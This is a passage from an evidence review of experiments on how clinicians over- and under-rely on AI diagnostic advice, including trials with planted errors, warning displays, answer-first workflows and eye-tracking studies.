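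Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Twenty-two physicians received unmodified recommendations, while the other 22 received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six vignettes. The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

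Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps, but most of these items earned a single point, while the most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 and a reasonable alternative 9. Anyone who accepted a wrong final diagnosis therefore lost much of the score for that case.

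Physicians who received unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages probably understate how much the errors lowered scores on the flawed cases. The registered plan was to compare scores on all six cases, but three of them had unaltered advice in both groups. If the errors did not lower scores on those three, a 14-point difference overall corresponds to about 28 points on the three flawed ones. Scores also varied more in the flawed-advice group, as expected if physicians did well on some cases and badly on others. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and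 wrong advice could hardly have misled the rest.

However, the comparison group received good advice, so the 14-point difference includes the benefit of good advice as well as any harm from wrong advice. Without a group that worked unaided, the two effects cannot be separated.

### Wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, raise a different objection to the Lahore trial. They argue that it shows the effect of wrong information, which could have come from any source, rather than a bias towards machines. A confident but mistaken assessment from a senior colleague may also mislead a physician. To call the result automation bias, researchers would have to show that the same mistake does more damage when people believe a machine made it.

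To settle whether physicians make these errors because the advice comes from a machine, researchers could give another group of physicians the same flawed recommendations and attribute them to a colleague. If that group did just as badly, the advice coming from a machine would not explain the errors.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run this comparison with chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The latter group regularly reads chest X-rays but has less training in doing so. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing as well as experts. Each participant diagnosed eight cases, two of which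 came with wrong advice supported by plausible but false findings.

Both groups of physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the supposed source of the advice made no significant difference. Each physician received wrong advice twice. Among radiologists, 27.5% gave the wrong diagnosis both times, and 28.3% rejected the advice both times. Among the other physicians, 41.7% were wrong both times, and 17.3% rejected the advice both times. Radiologists must therefore have accepted about 50% of the wrong advice, and the other physicians about 62%.

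This result supports the objection, but the study could have missed a modest effect of the label. The difference between the two sources was closer to significance among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.08) than among the radiologists (p = 0.18). The scoring was also crude, since any disagreement with wrong advice counted as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's alternative was wrong too.

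More importantly, changing the label tests only the effect of what physicians believe about the source, and colleagues also give advice differently from software. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and that the two can then discuss it. A language model may produce a long and fluent assessment before the physician has formed a view. Even if physicians give equal weight to identical sentences from either source, the way software delivers advice could make its errors harder to reject.

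Neither of the Lahore group's two trials compared a language model's advice with a colleague's, so they don't show whether wrong advice from a model misleads physicians more than wrong advice from a colleague. If the source makes no difference, hospitals may prevent fewer errors by teaching physicians about the weaknesses of AI than by getting them to commit to their own diagnosis before hearing anyone else's. Patients are at risk either way, but wrong advice from software could reach more of them, because software can advise on every patient in a department, while physicians ask colleagues about only some.

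### Doubting advice and still accepting it

Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment rated advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it about as often. Physicians also felt less confident about diagnoses that turned out to be wrong.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Their pilot study had 68 participants from a paid online panel, 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each read 21 short vignettes with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and the AI's advice was intentionally wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They then saw whether the AI had been right and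 gained or lost ten points.

Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and about five in six of the correct ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. They also trusted the wrong recommendations less, rating them about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors, but often accepted them anyway.

The figures are averages, so they don't show that people knowingly accepted errors. The participants who distrusted a wrong recommendation may have been mostly those who rejected it. Someone may also accept advice she doubts because she has no better alternative, as Alberdi and colleagues observed of people using tools they distrust. The participants had to accept or reject each recommendation as a whole, whereas a nurse on a ward could ask a physician. A hospital should still be careful about using a trust survey to judge whether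 its staff will reject bad advice.

The pilot also used different vignettes for right and wrong recommendations, in a fixed order, so differences between the vignettes could explain some of the results. One of the two sets had a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted 50 decisions that ran out of time as rejections. Excluding these decisions raises the acceptance rate for wrong advice slightly, to 51.7%.

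### Experience and AI training

More experienced clinicians usually accepted less wrong advice. They may be better at resisting bad suggestions, or they may know the answer more often. The mammography experiment had no unaided readings, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The aneurysm experiment offers better evidence of resistance. Without AI, each of the three experience groups gave the lowest suspicion rating to 18 or 19 of the 30 scans, and their ratings diverged only when the false marks appeared. However, there were only nine readers, so one or two unusual readers could have produced much of the pattern.

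Experience did not reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice either. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study still rated more than half of the wrongly labelled images incorrectly. In the chest X-ray study, neither years of practice nor any other measured characteristic significantly predicted which physicians within each specialty would keep following wrong advice. Some physicians with good overall scores followed it both times.

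Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, reported a sharper contrast between trainees and qualified clinicians. Their software marks sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggests whether the child meets them. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. The researchers included two cases that the software had got wrong, rather than inventing errors.

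Participants were right in 62.5% of decisions when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. When the software was wrong, trainees always made the wrong decision, while participants who had completed their training were right 66.7% of the time. The paper reports this difference between the groups as statistically significant.

These percentages rest on very few decisions. Only ten involved a wrong suggestion, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians, and they concerned two children who may have been harder to assess than the others. For one of these children, two of six decisions were right with the software and three of six without it. The researchers had also accidentally left a sentence in that child's notes stating that he had autism. Across all the cases, participants were right 66.7% of the time without the software, slightly more often than when the software gave them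 a correct suggestion. The study is a reason to look closely at trainees, but it can't establish how vulnerable they are to wrong suggestions.

None of these studies measured the effect of training in AI. Every physician in the Lahore trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the result shows that trained physicians can still go wrong, but not whether the course helped. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier randomised trial with 60 participants, also enrolled only physicians with AI training. To measure the benefit of a course, researchers would have to assign some physicians to take it and others to wait, then give both groups the same flawed advice. They should also include plenty of correct advice, to check whether the course only made physicians more suspicious, which would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

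### Adding a warning to the advice

After the mammography study, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the North American radiology society. The Lahore researchers tested a similar idea in a second trial, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate errors. Both groups received the same flawed advice, unlike in the first trial.

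One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or quite large.

The researchers call the display a behavioural nudge, a change in presentation that steers people's choices without restricting them. But the coloured light also gave physicians new information. According to the registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The light was red if the average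 fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three models reported 100% confidence, and orange otherwise.

A physician who saw a red light could have reread the patient's history and found the mistake herself, or she could have concluded that the advice was probably wrong and dropped it without checking. Both responses would raise her score, but in the second she would have relied on one AI output to correct another, and a mistaken green light could mislead her just as the original advice had.

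Further comparison groups could separate these explanations. One group might see only ChatGPT's general accuracy, with no information about the particular case. Another might see a reminder to check the advice, as prominent as the informative light but placed on randomly chosen cases. If the reminder helped as much as the light, attention would be the more likely explanation. If only the light helped, physicians probably benefited from the extra opinions. Records of how long physicians spent on each case and which findings they reopened would also help separate the explanations.

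The planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. The researchers had altered the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was partly rating mistakes it hadn't made. It may be much less likely to flag its own mistakes, and the other two models could make the same ones if they were trained on similar material. A fair test would use errors the model made itself.

The 7.6-point gain cannot be compared with the 14.0 points from the first trial to estimate how much of the harm the warning removed, because the trials used different models and participants, and the second had no group with error-free advice. The average also includes cases with correct advice, so some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting good advice more readily when the light was green.

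### Whether people catch rare errors less often

In all of these experiments, errors were common:

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms (30%), after 10 with correct advice | 20% to 46% rated correctly with wrong advice |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 cases (25%) | About 50% of wrong advice accepted by radiologists, 62% by other physicians |
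| Leroy and colleagues | 10 of 42 decisions made with the software (24%) | 40% correct with wrong advice |
| First Lahore trial | 3 of 6 vignettes (50%), in one group | Average score 14 points lower than with unmodified advice |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 vignettes (52%) | 50% of wrong advice accepted |

Sánchez notes that the error rate in the mammography experiment was far above that of systems in clinical use. Some deployed tools do err as often, however, and he cites a sepsis warning system, used in hundreds of US hospitals, whose alerts were false about 88% of the time. But a good image-reading system may err so rarely that a radiologist sees hundreds of correct results between errors.

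People probably catch fewer errors when errors are rare. Checking takes time, and a clinician who has checked 200 correct results in a row has less reason to check the next one than a participant who finds a mistake in every third case. If this is right, the experiments understate how often clinicians would accept a given error at work.

None of these studies varied the error rate to test whether a run of correct advice makes people less careful, and their tasks and participants were too different for comparisons between studies to help. The pilot with nurses offers a small clue. Its first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. Only 28 of 68 participants (41%) accepted that first error, compared with 51% acceptance across the ten later errors, by which time everyone had learned from the feedback that the AI was often wrong. If a run of correct advice made people less careful,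 one would expect the opposite. But four correct cases are a very short run, and the fifth recommendation may have been easier to recognise as wrong.

Related research varies how common the disease is. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how breast radiologists read a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The study is relevant because most experiments also include more disease than a clinic would see, but a radiologist who expects more cancers does not necessarily expect more mistakes from the software.

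A direct test would keep the wrong advice the same and vary the number of correct cases around it. One group might see five errors among 20 cases, and another the same five among 250. Since the errors would be identical, a difference in how many people caught them would be due to their rarity. It would be hard to persuade clinicians to read 250 cases.

A more accurate tool could do less harm in total even if clinicians miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose a tool is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases and clinicians accept half of those errors, or 150. If a better tool is wrong in only 20 cases and clinicians accept 80% of those errors, they accept 16. A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch a tool's errors needs to know both the share they catch, which is useful for judging human oversight, and the number they accept per 1,000 cases, which is a better guide to total risk.

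### How far the results apply to real care

None of the participants was treating a patient, so they may have taken less care than they would at work, particularly in the online studies. The chest X-ray experiment took about 10 to 15 minutes, or less than two minutes per case, including the questions about the advice. But haste can't be the whole explanation, because physicians in the first Lahore trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette and still did worse with flawed advice.

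Clinicians also have chances to correct errors in real work that they don't have in a vignette. A physician can examine the patient again, order a test or change the treatment if it fails, and many screening programmes have a second radiologist read each mammogram. Accepting wrong advice in an experiment therefore doesn't mean that a patient would have been harmed. But wrong advice may also be harder to notice in real work. A vignette usually gathers the relevant facts on a page or two, while on a busy ward the finding that contradicts the advice may be buried in an old note, and the clinician has other patients waiting.

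Newer models have replaced both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1, and the mammography and chest X-ray experiments did not use a working AI. This matters less than it might seem, because the researchers chose the errors, so a better model would not have changed what the participants saw. Better models do change how often errors occur, and perhaps what kind they are. If newer systems make fewer obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to spot than those the researchers planted. An experiment that gave clinicians a current model's own mistakes would better show how they would handle that model's errors. It would also need an unaided group to allow for the difficulty of the cases.

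## Experiments on rejecting correct advice

Case reviews can miss that a physician rejected correct advice. If she dismisses a correct warning of embolism and treats the patient for pneumonia, a reviewer would probably record a missed diagnosis and might never check whether a warning had appeared, because physicians also make this mistake without software. Following a wrong risk score is easier to detect because the reviewer can see the wrong score beside the wrong decision.

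Researchers who plant errors in the advice also tend to overlook rejections of correct advice, because they use the cases with correct advice mainly as a baseline and a wrong answer there looks like ordinary inaccuracy. Choudhury and colleagues did count these rejections, and found that nurses and physicians rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations (16.5%). But participants didn't give a judgment before seeing the advice, so the count can't isolate underreliance in the strict sense.

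### Dermatologists who kept their first answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recorded clinicians' judgments before showing them the AI's advice. They asked 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through the German professional association, to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The dermatologists then saw a simulated AI's rating and could change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

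In 1,384 judgments the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 139 of these, a relative AI reliance of 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 judgments, a relative self-reliance of 85.6%. The published counts also show where their final errors came from:

| How the final error arose | Judgments | Share of final errors |
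|---|---|---|
| Kept a wrong answer against correct advice | 1,245 | 66% |
| Wrong at first, and the AI was wrong too | 543 | 29% |
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 82 | 4% |
| Gave up a right answer that the AI shared | 6 | Under 1% |

Underreliance produced 15 times as many errors as overreliance. With the AI's help, the dermatologists' accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%. It would have reached 79% if they had followed the AI every time.

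The dermatologists switched to wrong advice slightly more often (14.4%) than to correct advice (10.0%), so their high self-reliance does not show good judgment. Küper and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the dermatologists could partly tell correct advice from wrong, because on average they moved the slider a little further towards correct advice.

The scoring rule may explain the disagreement, because Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong. If the lesion is malignant, a dermatologist who starts at 30 and sees correct advice at 80 has to move 31 of the 50 points toward it before her answer counts as right. One who starts at 70 and sees wrong advice at 20 is counted as wrong after moving only 10 of the 50. So for people who start well to one side of the midpoint, it takes a smaller shift to lose a right answer than to correct a wrong one. But the cut-offs alone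 don't explain the low reliance, since the average weight of advice was only about 0.1.

### Ear infections and years of experience

The Swedish physicians and medical students in the study by Hedman and colleagues switched far more often. The 259 participants diagnosed 21 eardrum images, first alone and then with a fictitious AI that was right on 18. They adopted the correct advice in 784 of the 1,530 cases where only the AI was right (51%), and kept their own answer in 148 of the 322 cases where only they were right (46%).

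Part of the difference probably comes from how the two studies collected the second answer. The dermatologists' slider stayed where they had left it, so rejecting the advice took no effort. The Swedish participants saw the images again in a new order and had to give a new answer for each.

The 51% is also uncertain, because the paper reports 75% accuracy with AI but its table of counts gives 70%. The difference is in the cases where the AI's advice was correct. If all the correct answers missing from the table were initial mistakes that participants corrected after seeing the advice, relative AI reliance would be about two-thirds.

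Hedman and colleagues report their results by experience as ratios of automation bias and detrimental algorithmic aversion. Converted into percentages, they show how often each group followed advice that contradicted a first judgment:

| Experience | Algorithmic aversion | Correct advice followed | Automation bias | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.1 | 48% | 1.4 | 58% |
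| 5 years or less | 1.0 | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 6–10 years | 0.75 | 57% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 11 years or more | 0.68 | 60% | 0.9 | 47% |

The most experienced physicians were better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Students followed wrong advice more often than correct advice, which may be partly because the images shown with wrong advice were harder. Without AI, participants had correctly diagnosed only 41% of those images, compared with 67% of the others, so they had less reason to be confident in their own diagnoses when the AI was wrong.

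Dermatologists with more years in practice, by contrast, trusted the AI less and were less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. They were not measurably more accurate than their less experienced colleagues. In Sweden, the most experienced physicians were also the most accurate without AI (69%, against 61% for the least experienced). Their greater skill, rather than years of practice alone, may have helped them recognise which advice to accept.

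### A language model that outscored its users

The best-known result on unused advice comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a late-2023 experiment in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The GPT-4 group's median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

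The trial doesn't establish that the physicians saw the right answers and rejected them. They wrote their own questions to the model, whereas the researchers tested it alone with a prompt they had refined. A physician who asked only about the causes of a rash might never have received the diagnosis. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting could improve the results.

The scoring may also have favoured the model. Most of the 19 points were for listing plausible diagnoses and the findings for and against each, and only 2 were for the final diagnosis. A physician in a hurry could lose points by leaving out an obvious finding, even if she had accepted the model's diagnosis. The model's score also came from only three runs through the cases, so its lead of 16 percentage points over physicians working without it had a wide confidence interval (2 to 30).

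Later trials found larger benefits. Researchers at LUMS, a university in Lahore, led *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which the university says has since appeared in *Nature Health*. In that trial, physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. The model alone still scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians using it. The unaided physicians scored much lower than those in the American trial, which left more room for improvement.

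### Separate answers, then a comparison

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to remove the prompting problem. They used the same vignettes and scoring method as Goh and colleagues, but had clinicians paste each whole case into a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions. The model produced its own diagnoses and next steps. It could then mark where these agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticise each diagnosis.

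Seventy clinicians took part. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group first wrote down their own answers, which also served as the unaided baseline, and then had to keep or revise them after seeing the analysis. The second arrangement is a form of cognitive forcing, which requires people to think about a problem before they can accept advice on it.

| | Average score |
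|---|---|
| Clinicians' answers before seeing AI | 75% |
| Clinician answers first, then sees AI | 82% |
| Clinician sees AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently the median. Neither the gap between the two groups nor the AI's small lead was statistically significant. The clinicians came much closer to the model's own score than those in the 2023 trial, which supports the view that prompting had been part of the problem. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, but no group in their trial used ordinary GPT-4, and more of their participants had experience with such tools.

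Committing to an answer first appeared to have two drawbacks. Clinicians who did so scored 8.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. They also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case against 631. That difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds, or about half an hour over 20 patients, and became significant in an analysis that excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

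Clinicians may have stuck to their first answers, but the model could also have caused the lower scores. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers in with the case, and the model often repeated those answers despite instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, and 3% of the time when the model answered first. If a model repeats a clinician's mistake, the clinician receives no correct advice to reject, and a reliance measure counts the case as agreement. Software could prevent this by having the model produce its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer.

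The trial does not show whether cognitive forcing protects clinicians from bad advice, which is its usual purpose, because the researchers planted no errors and did not report separate results for cases where the model was wrong. But after seeing the AI's output, the clinicians who answered first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

### Underweighting and double counting

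*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) offers a more precise explanation of why clinicians fail to benefit from accurate advice. In the experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each abnormality, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They used the assessments of five specialist chest radiologists as the reference standard.

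The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its estimates moved their own about 18% closer to them, but on average became no more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI rated an abnormality as very unlikely, and fell when its estimate was near the middle of the scale. Seeing the estimates also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had confidently ruled out an abnormality less accurate.

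To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. Their model uses odds, the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{strength of AI evidence}) + d \times \log(\text{odds from own reading})$$

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner gives the AI's evidence (*b*) and her own (*d*) a weight of 1 each, and counts only what the AI adds to her own reading. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own (*b* smaller than *d*), and called this automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their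 own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

A hypothetical example shows how these mistakes interact. A radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output is nine times as likely with pneumonia as without it. Suppose first that the AI has detected something she overlooked. She should multiply her odds by nine, giving 9 to 4, or 69%. If she gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies them by three, the square root of nine, and reaches only 43%. If she orders follow-up only above 50%, she won't order it, and so rejects correct advice.

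Now suppose the AI responded only to the same faint shadow that she had already considered. Its output then adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 20%. If she treats it as new evidence and again gives it half weight, she moves to 43%, which is too far towards the AI even though she underweighted its output.

Underweighting alone would waste some of the AI's value but would not make decisions worse. In the model, a radiologist who makes only that mistake adjusts her assessment in the right direction but not far enough, so she changes a decision only when the ideal reasoner would too. Double counting explains how AI advice can do harm. Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance, unless training can correct how radiologists combine the evidence.

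The equation describes the radiologists' estimates but may not describe how they reasoned. Agarwal and colleagues leave open the possibility that the radiologists reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked. The AI was also an older image classifier that gave only probabilities. A language model that explains which finding led to its conclusion might make double counting easier to notice, though this experiment didn't test one.

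### Rejection based on facts the model lacked

Some rejections are justified because the clinician has information that the software lacked. The radiologists' AI was given only the X-ray. An opaque patch on a lung might be pus from pneumonia or blood from a cancer, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. A radiologist who knows about the cough has a good reason to depart from an estimate based on the image alone. Access to clinical history reduced the radiologists' average deviation from the reference standard by 4%.

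But having such information did not make clinicians detectably better at using the AI. The AI's effect on their accuracy was about the same whether or not they had the patient's history. A clinician may know a relevant fact and still misjudge how far to adjust the AI's advice because of it.

Whether a rejection counts as underreliance also depends on whether the advice was wrong. Suppose a model gives a high embolism score without access to yesterday's clear CT scan, and a physician rejects the score because of that scan. Her rejection counts as correct self-reliance if the patient has no clot, but as underreliance if one has formed since the scan, even though her reasoning was sensible. Fok and Weld's strategy-graded view would treat the two decisions alike. To apply it, an evaluator would need to know which facts she used, whether the model had them, and how often rejections on those grounds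 are correct.

The dermatology and ear-infection studies largely avoid this complication. Participants had no private information about the patients, and the Swedish participants read the same short history for every image. So when participants rejected correct advice, it could not have been because they knew facts about the patient that the AI lacked.

### Possible causes

Seeing software make a mistake can make people less willing to follow its later advice. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every vignette whether the AI had been right, and trust fell by an estimated half a point on a seven-point scale over the session. This was a small fall given that more than half of the advice was wrong, and it appeared in only one of the two sets of vignettes. The explanation also fits the dermatologists poorly, because they weren't told which advice had been wrong until they had finished,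 though some may have noticed errors themselves or been put off by an earlier tool.

Only 16% of the radiologists thought the system was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice, so a low opinion of AI does not seem to explain their behaviour either. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain it, since offering a randomly chosen group a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

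Confidence has more support as a cause, though the evidence is mixed. Dermatologists who placed their first rating near either end of the slider moved less towards the AI, but they were also right more often, so some of their confidence was justified. Confidence was associated with keeping correct answers against wrong advice, but not significantly with rejecting correct advice. Experience was associated with rejecting correct advice, even though the more experienced dermatologists were no more accurate. Dermatologists' belief that long practice makes them more accurate than the AI could therefore be a larger problem than their confidence about a particular lesion.

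The timing of advice may matter as much as clinicians' attitudes toward it. The dermatologists, and the clinicians who answered first in the trial by Everett and colleagues, had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived. On a ward, a physician who has already entered an order must also change it to follow the advice, which takes time and may mean explaining the change to a nurse or patient. An experiment that randomly varied when identical advice appeared would test the effect of timing better than the existing comparisons, in which the interface or the advice also changed.

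Fear of liability is a plausible reason for rejecting correct advice, but these experiments did not test it, since participants could not be sued for getting a vignette wrong. The fear could also lead a physician to accept advice, because she might have to defend ignoring a warning as well as following a machine.

### What scepticism costs

The dermatologists with lower trust overrelied less and underrelied more. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with relative AI reliance about 5 percentage points higher and relative self-reliance about 7 points lower. The relationship was weak. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in the two ratios, but their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%.

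The 5-point gain outweighs the 7-point loss because the dermatologists had many more opportunities to correct a mistake than to be misled. With the higher trust, they would correct about 69 more wrong answers across their cases and lose about 40 right ones. These are associations, so raising trust deliberately might not have the same effect.

The same arithmetic can test any measure meant to make clinicians more cautious. With 1,384 chances to benefit from the AI and 569 to be misled by it, a warning that reduced the use of right advice by one percentage point would have to reduce the use of wrong advice by more than 2.4 points to help overall. In the Swedish study, the required reduction would be about 4.8 points. Both thresholds would be lower if following wrong advice did more harm than rejecting right advice, as when the AI wrongly advises sending home a patient with a clot.

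None of these experiments randomly made some clinicians more sceptical and then measured both how often they accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. The closest is the comparison of workflows by Everett and colleagues. Clinicians who answered before seeing the model's advice had worse final diagnoses and next steps, but the model's tendency to repeat clinicians' answers makes this result hard to interpret. The Lahore trial of warnings, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, combined good and bad advice in its overall score, so that score can't separate the two errors.

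The trade-off is not inevitable, since the most experienced Swedish physicians accepted more right advice and less wrong advice than the other participants in their study. They seem to have been better at judging eardrums, a skill that a general warning about AI would not teach. A warning about a specific case could help if it appeared mostly when the advice was wrong. A warning that appeared equally often with right and wrong advice would not help clinicians tell them apart, and would probably lead them to reject more of both.

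## Studies of whether clinicians read explanations and patient data

In the constructed embolism case, the risk score came with a list of factors that included "no recent surgery". A physician might send the patient home without looking at the list, or after reading it but not connecting it with the scar on the patient's knee. These two failures look the same in an experiment that records only final decisions, so some researchers observe how clinicians reach a decision, including where they look, what they open and what they say as they work.

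### What each method records

| Method | What researchers learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Where the clinician's eyes rest, in what order and for how long | Whether she understood or believed what she saw |
| Click and chart-access logs | Which items she opened, and when | Whether she read them, or already knew what they contained |
| Order of viewing | Whether she saw an item before or after she decided | Whether an item she saw earlier influenced her |
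| Thinking aloud | The reasons and doubts she puts into words | Reasons she doesn't mention, and what she would have done in silence |

Records of clicks and eye movements can rule out an influence more reliably than they can prove one. If a physician never opened the list of factors, it almost certainly didn't affect her decision. But if she looked at it for eight seconds, she may have checked it, misread it or been thinking about another patient.

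Knowing when a clinician viewed information can rule it out as an influence on a decision. Suppose the software keeps information about the model, such as its accuracy in earlier tests, behind a tab. A physician switches to the model's advice after 40 seconds but doesn't open the tab until 55 seconds. The information can't have caused the switch, although it may have reassured her afterwards. A count of physicians who opened the tab would still include her.

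Asking clinicians to think aloud reveals reasoning that the other methods miss. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians talked through their decisions while considering treatment recommendations from an AI model. Visual explanations did not appear to change how often they agreed with the model, but the clinicians used the recommendations in four ways that a count of agreement would not have shown. Some ignored every recommendation, some accepted at least part of every one, some accepted or rejected each one as a whole, and some "negotiated", following some elements and adjusting others.

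Speaking during a task can change how people approach it and adds to their mental load. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, give these as reasons to prefer eye tracking, which also produces numbers that researchers can compare directly.

### Explanations that go unread

Nagendran and colleagues ran their experiment in a simulated intensive care unit in London. Nineteen physicians wore glasses that tracked their pupils and filmed what they saw. Each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician examined a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart, then told a nurse how much fluid to give over the next hour and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then displayed a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and physicians could revise their own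 doses. For two of the six patients, the researchers set the recommended doses dangerously high or low.

Each recommendation came with four explanations. The first described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, and the second gave the predicted change in the risk of death. The third ranked the five patient measurements that influenced the model most, and the fourth listed the three past cases that had influenced it most.

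The physicians looked more at the AI screen when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place), compared with 704 when it was safe. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a study. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. But if 94 and 75 are averages for each of the four explanations, as they appear to be, the four account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. Physicians may therefore have looked at the explanations somewhat more when the advice looked wrong.

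The physicians also looked at the explanations in general, which drew three to six times as much gaze as chance would predict, given the area each one took up in their field of view. The list of past cases drew the most gaze by this measure, yet the physicians rated it the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 3.2 for the explanations overall. A designer who treated gaze as a sign of value would therefore have kept the explanation that physicians found least useful. The list also contained a lot of text, so they may have looked at it for longer because it was slow to read.

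Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful physicians rated an explanation and how much they looked at it. They report that such ratings also predicted behaviour poorly in their earlier vignette experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*.

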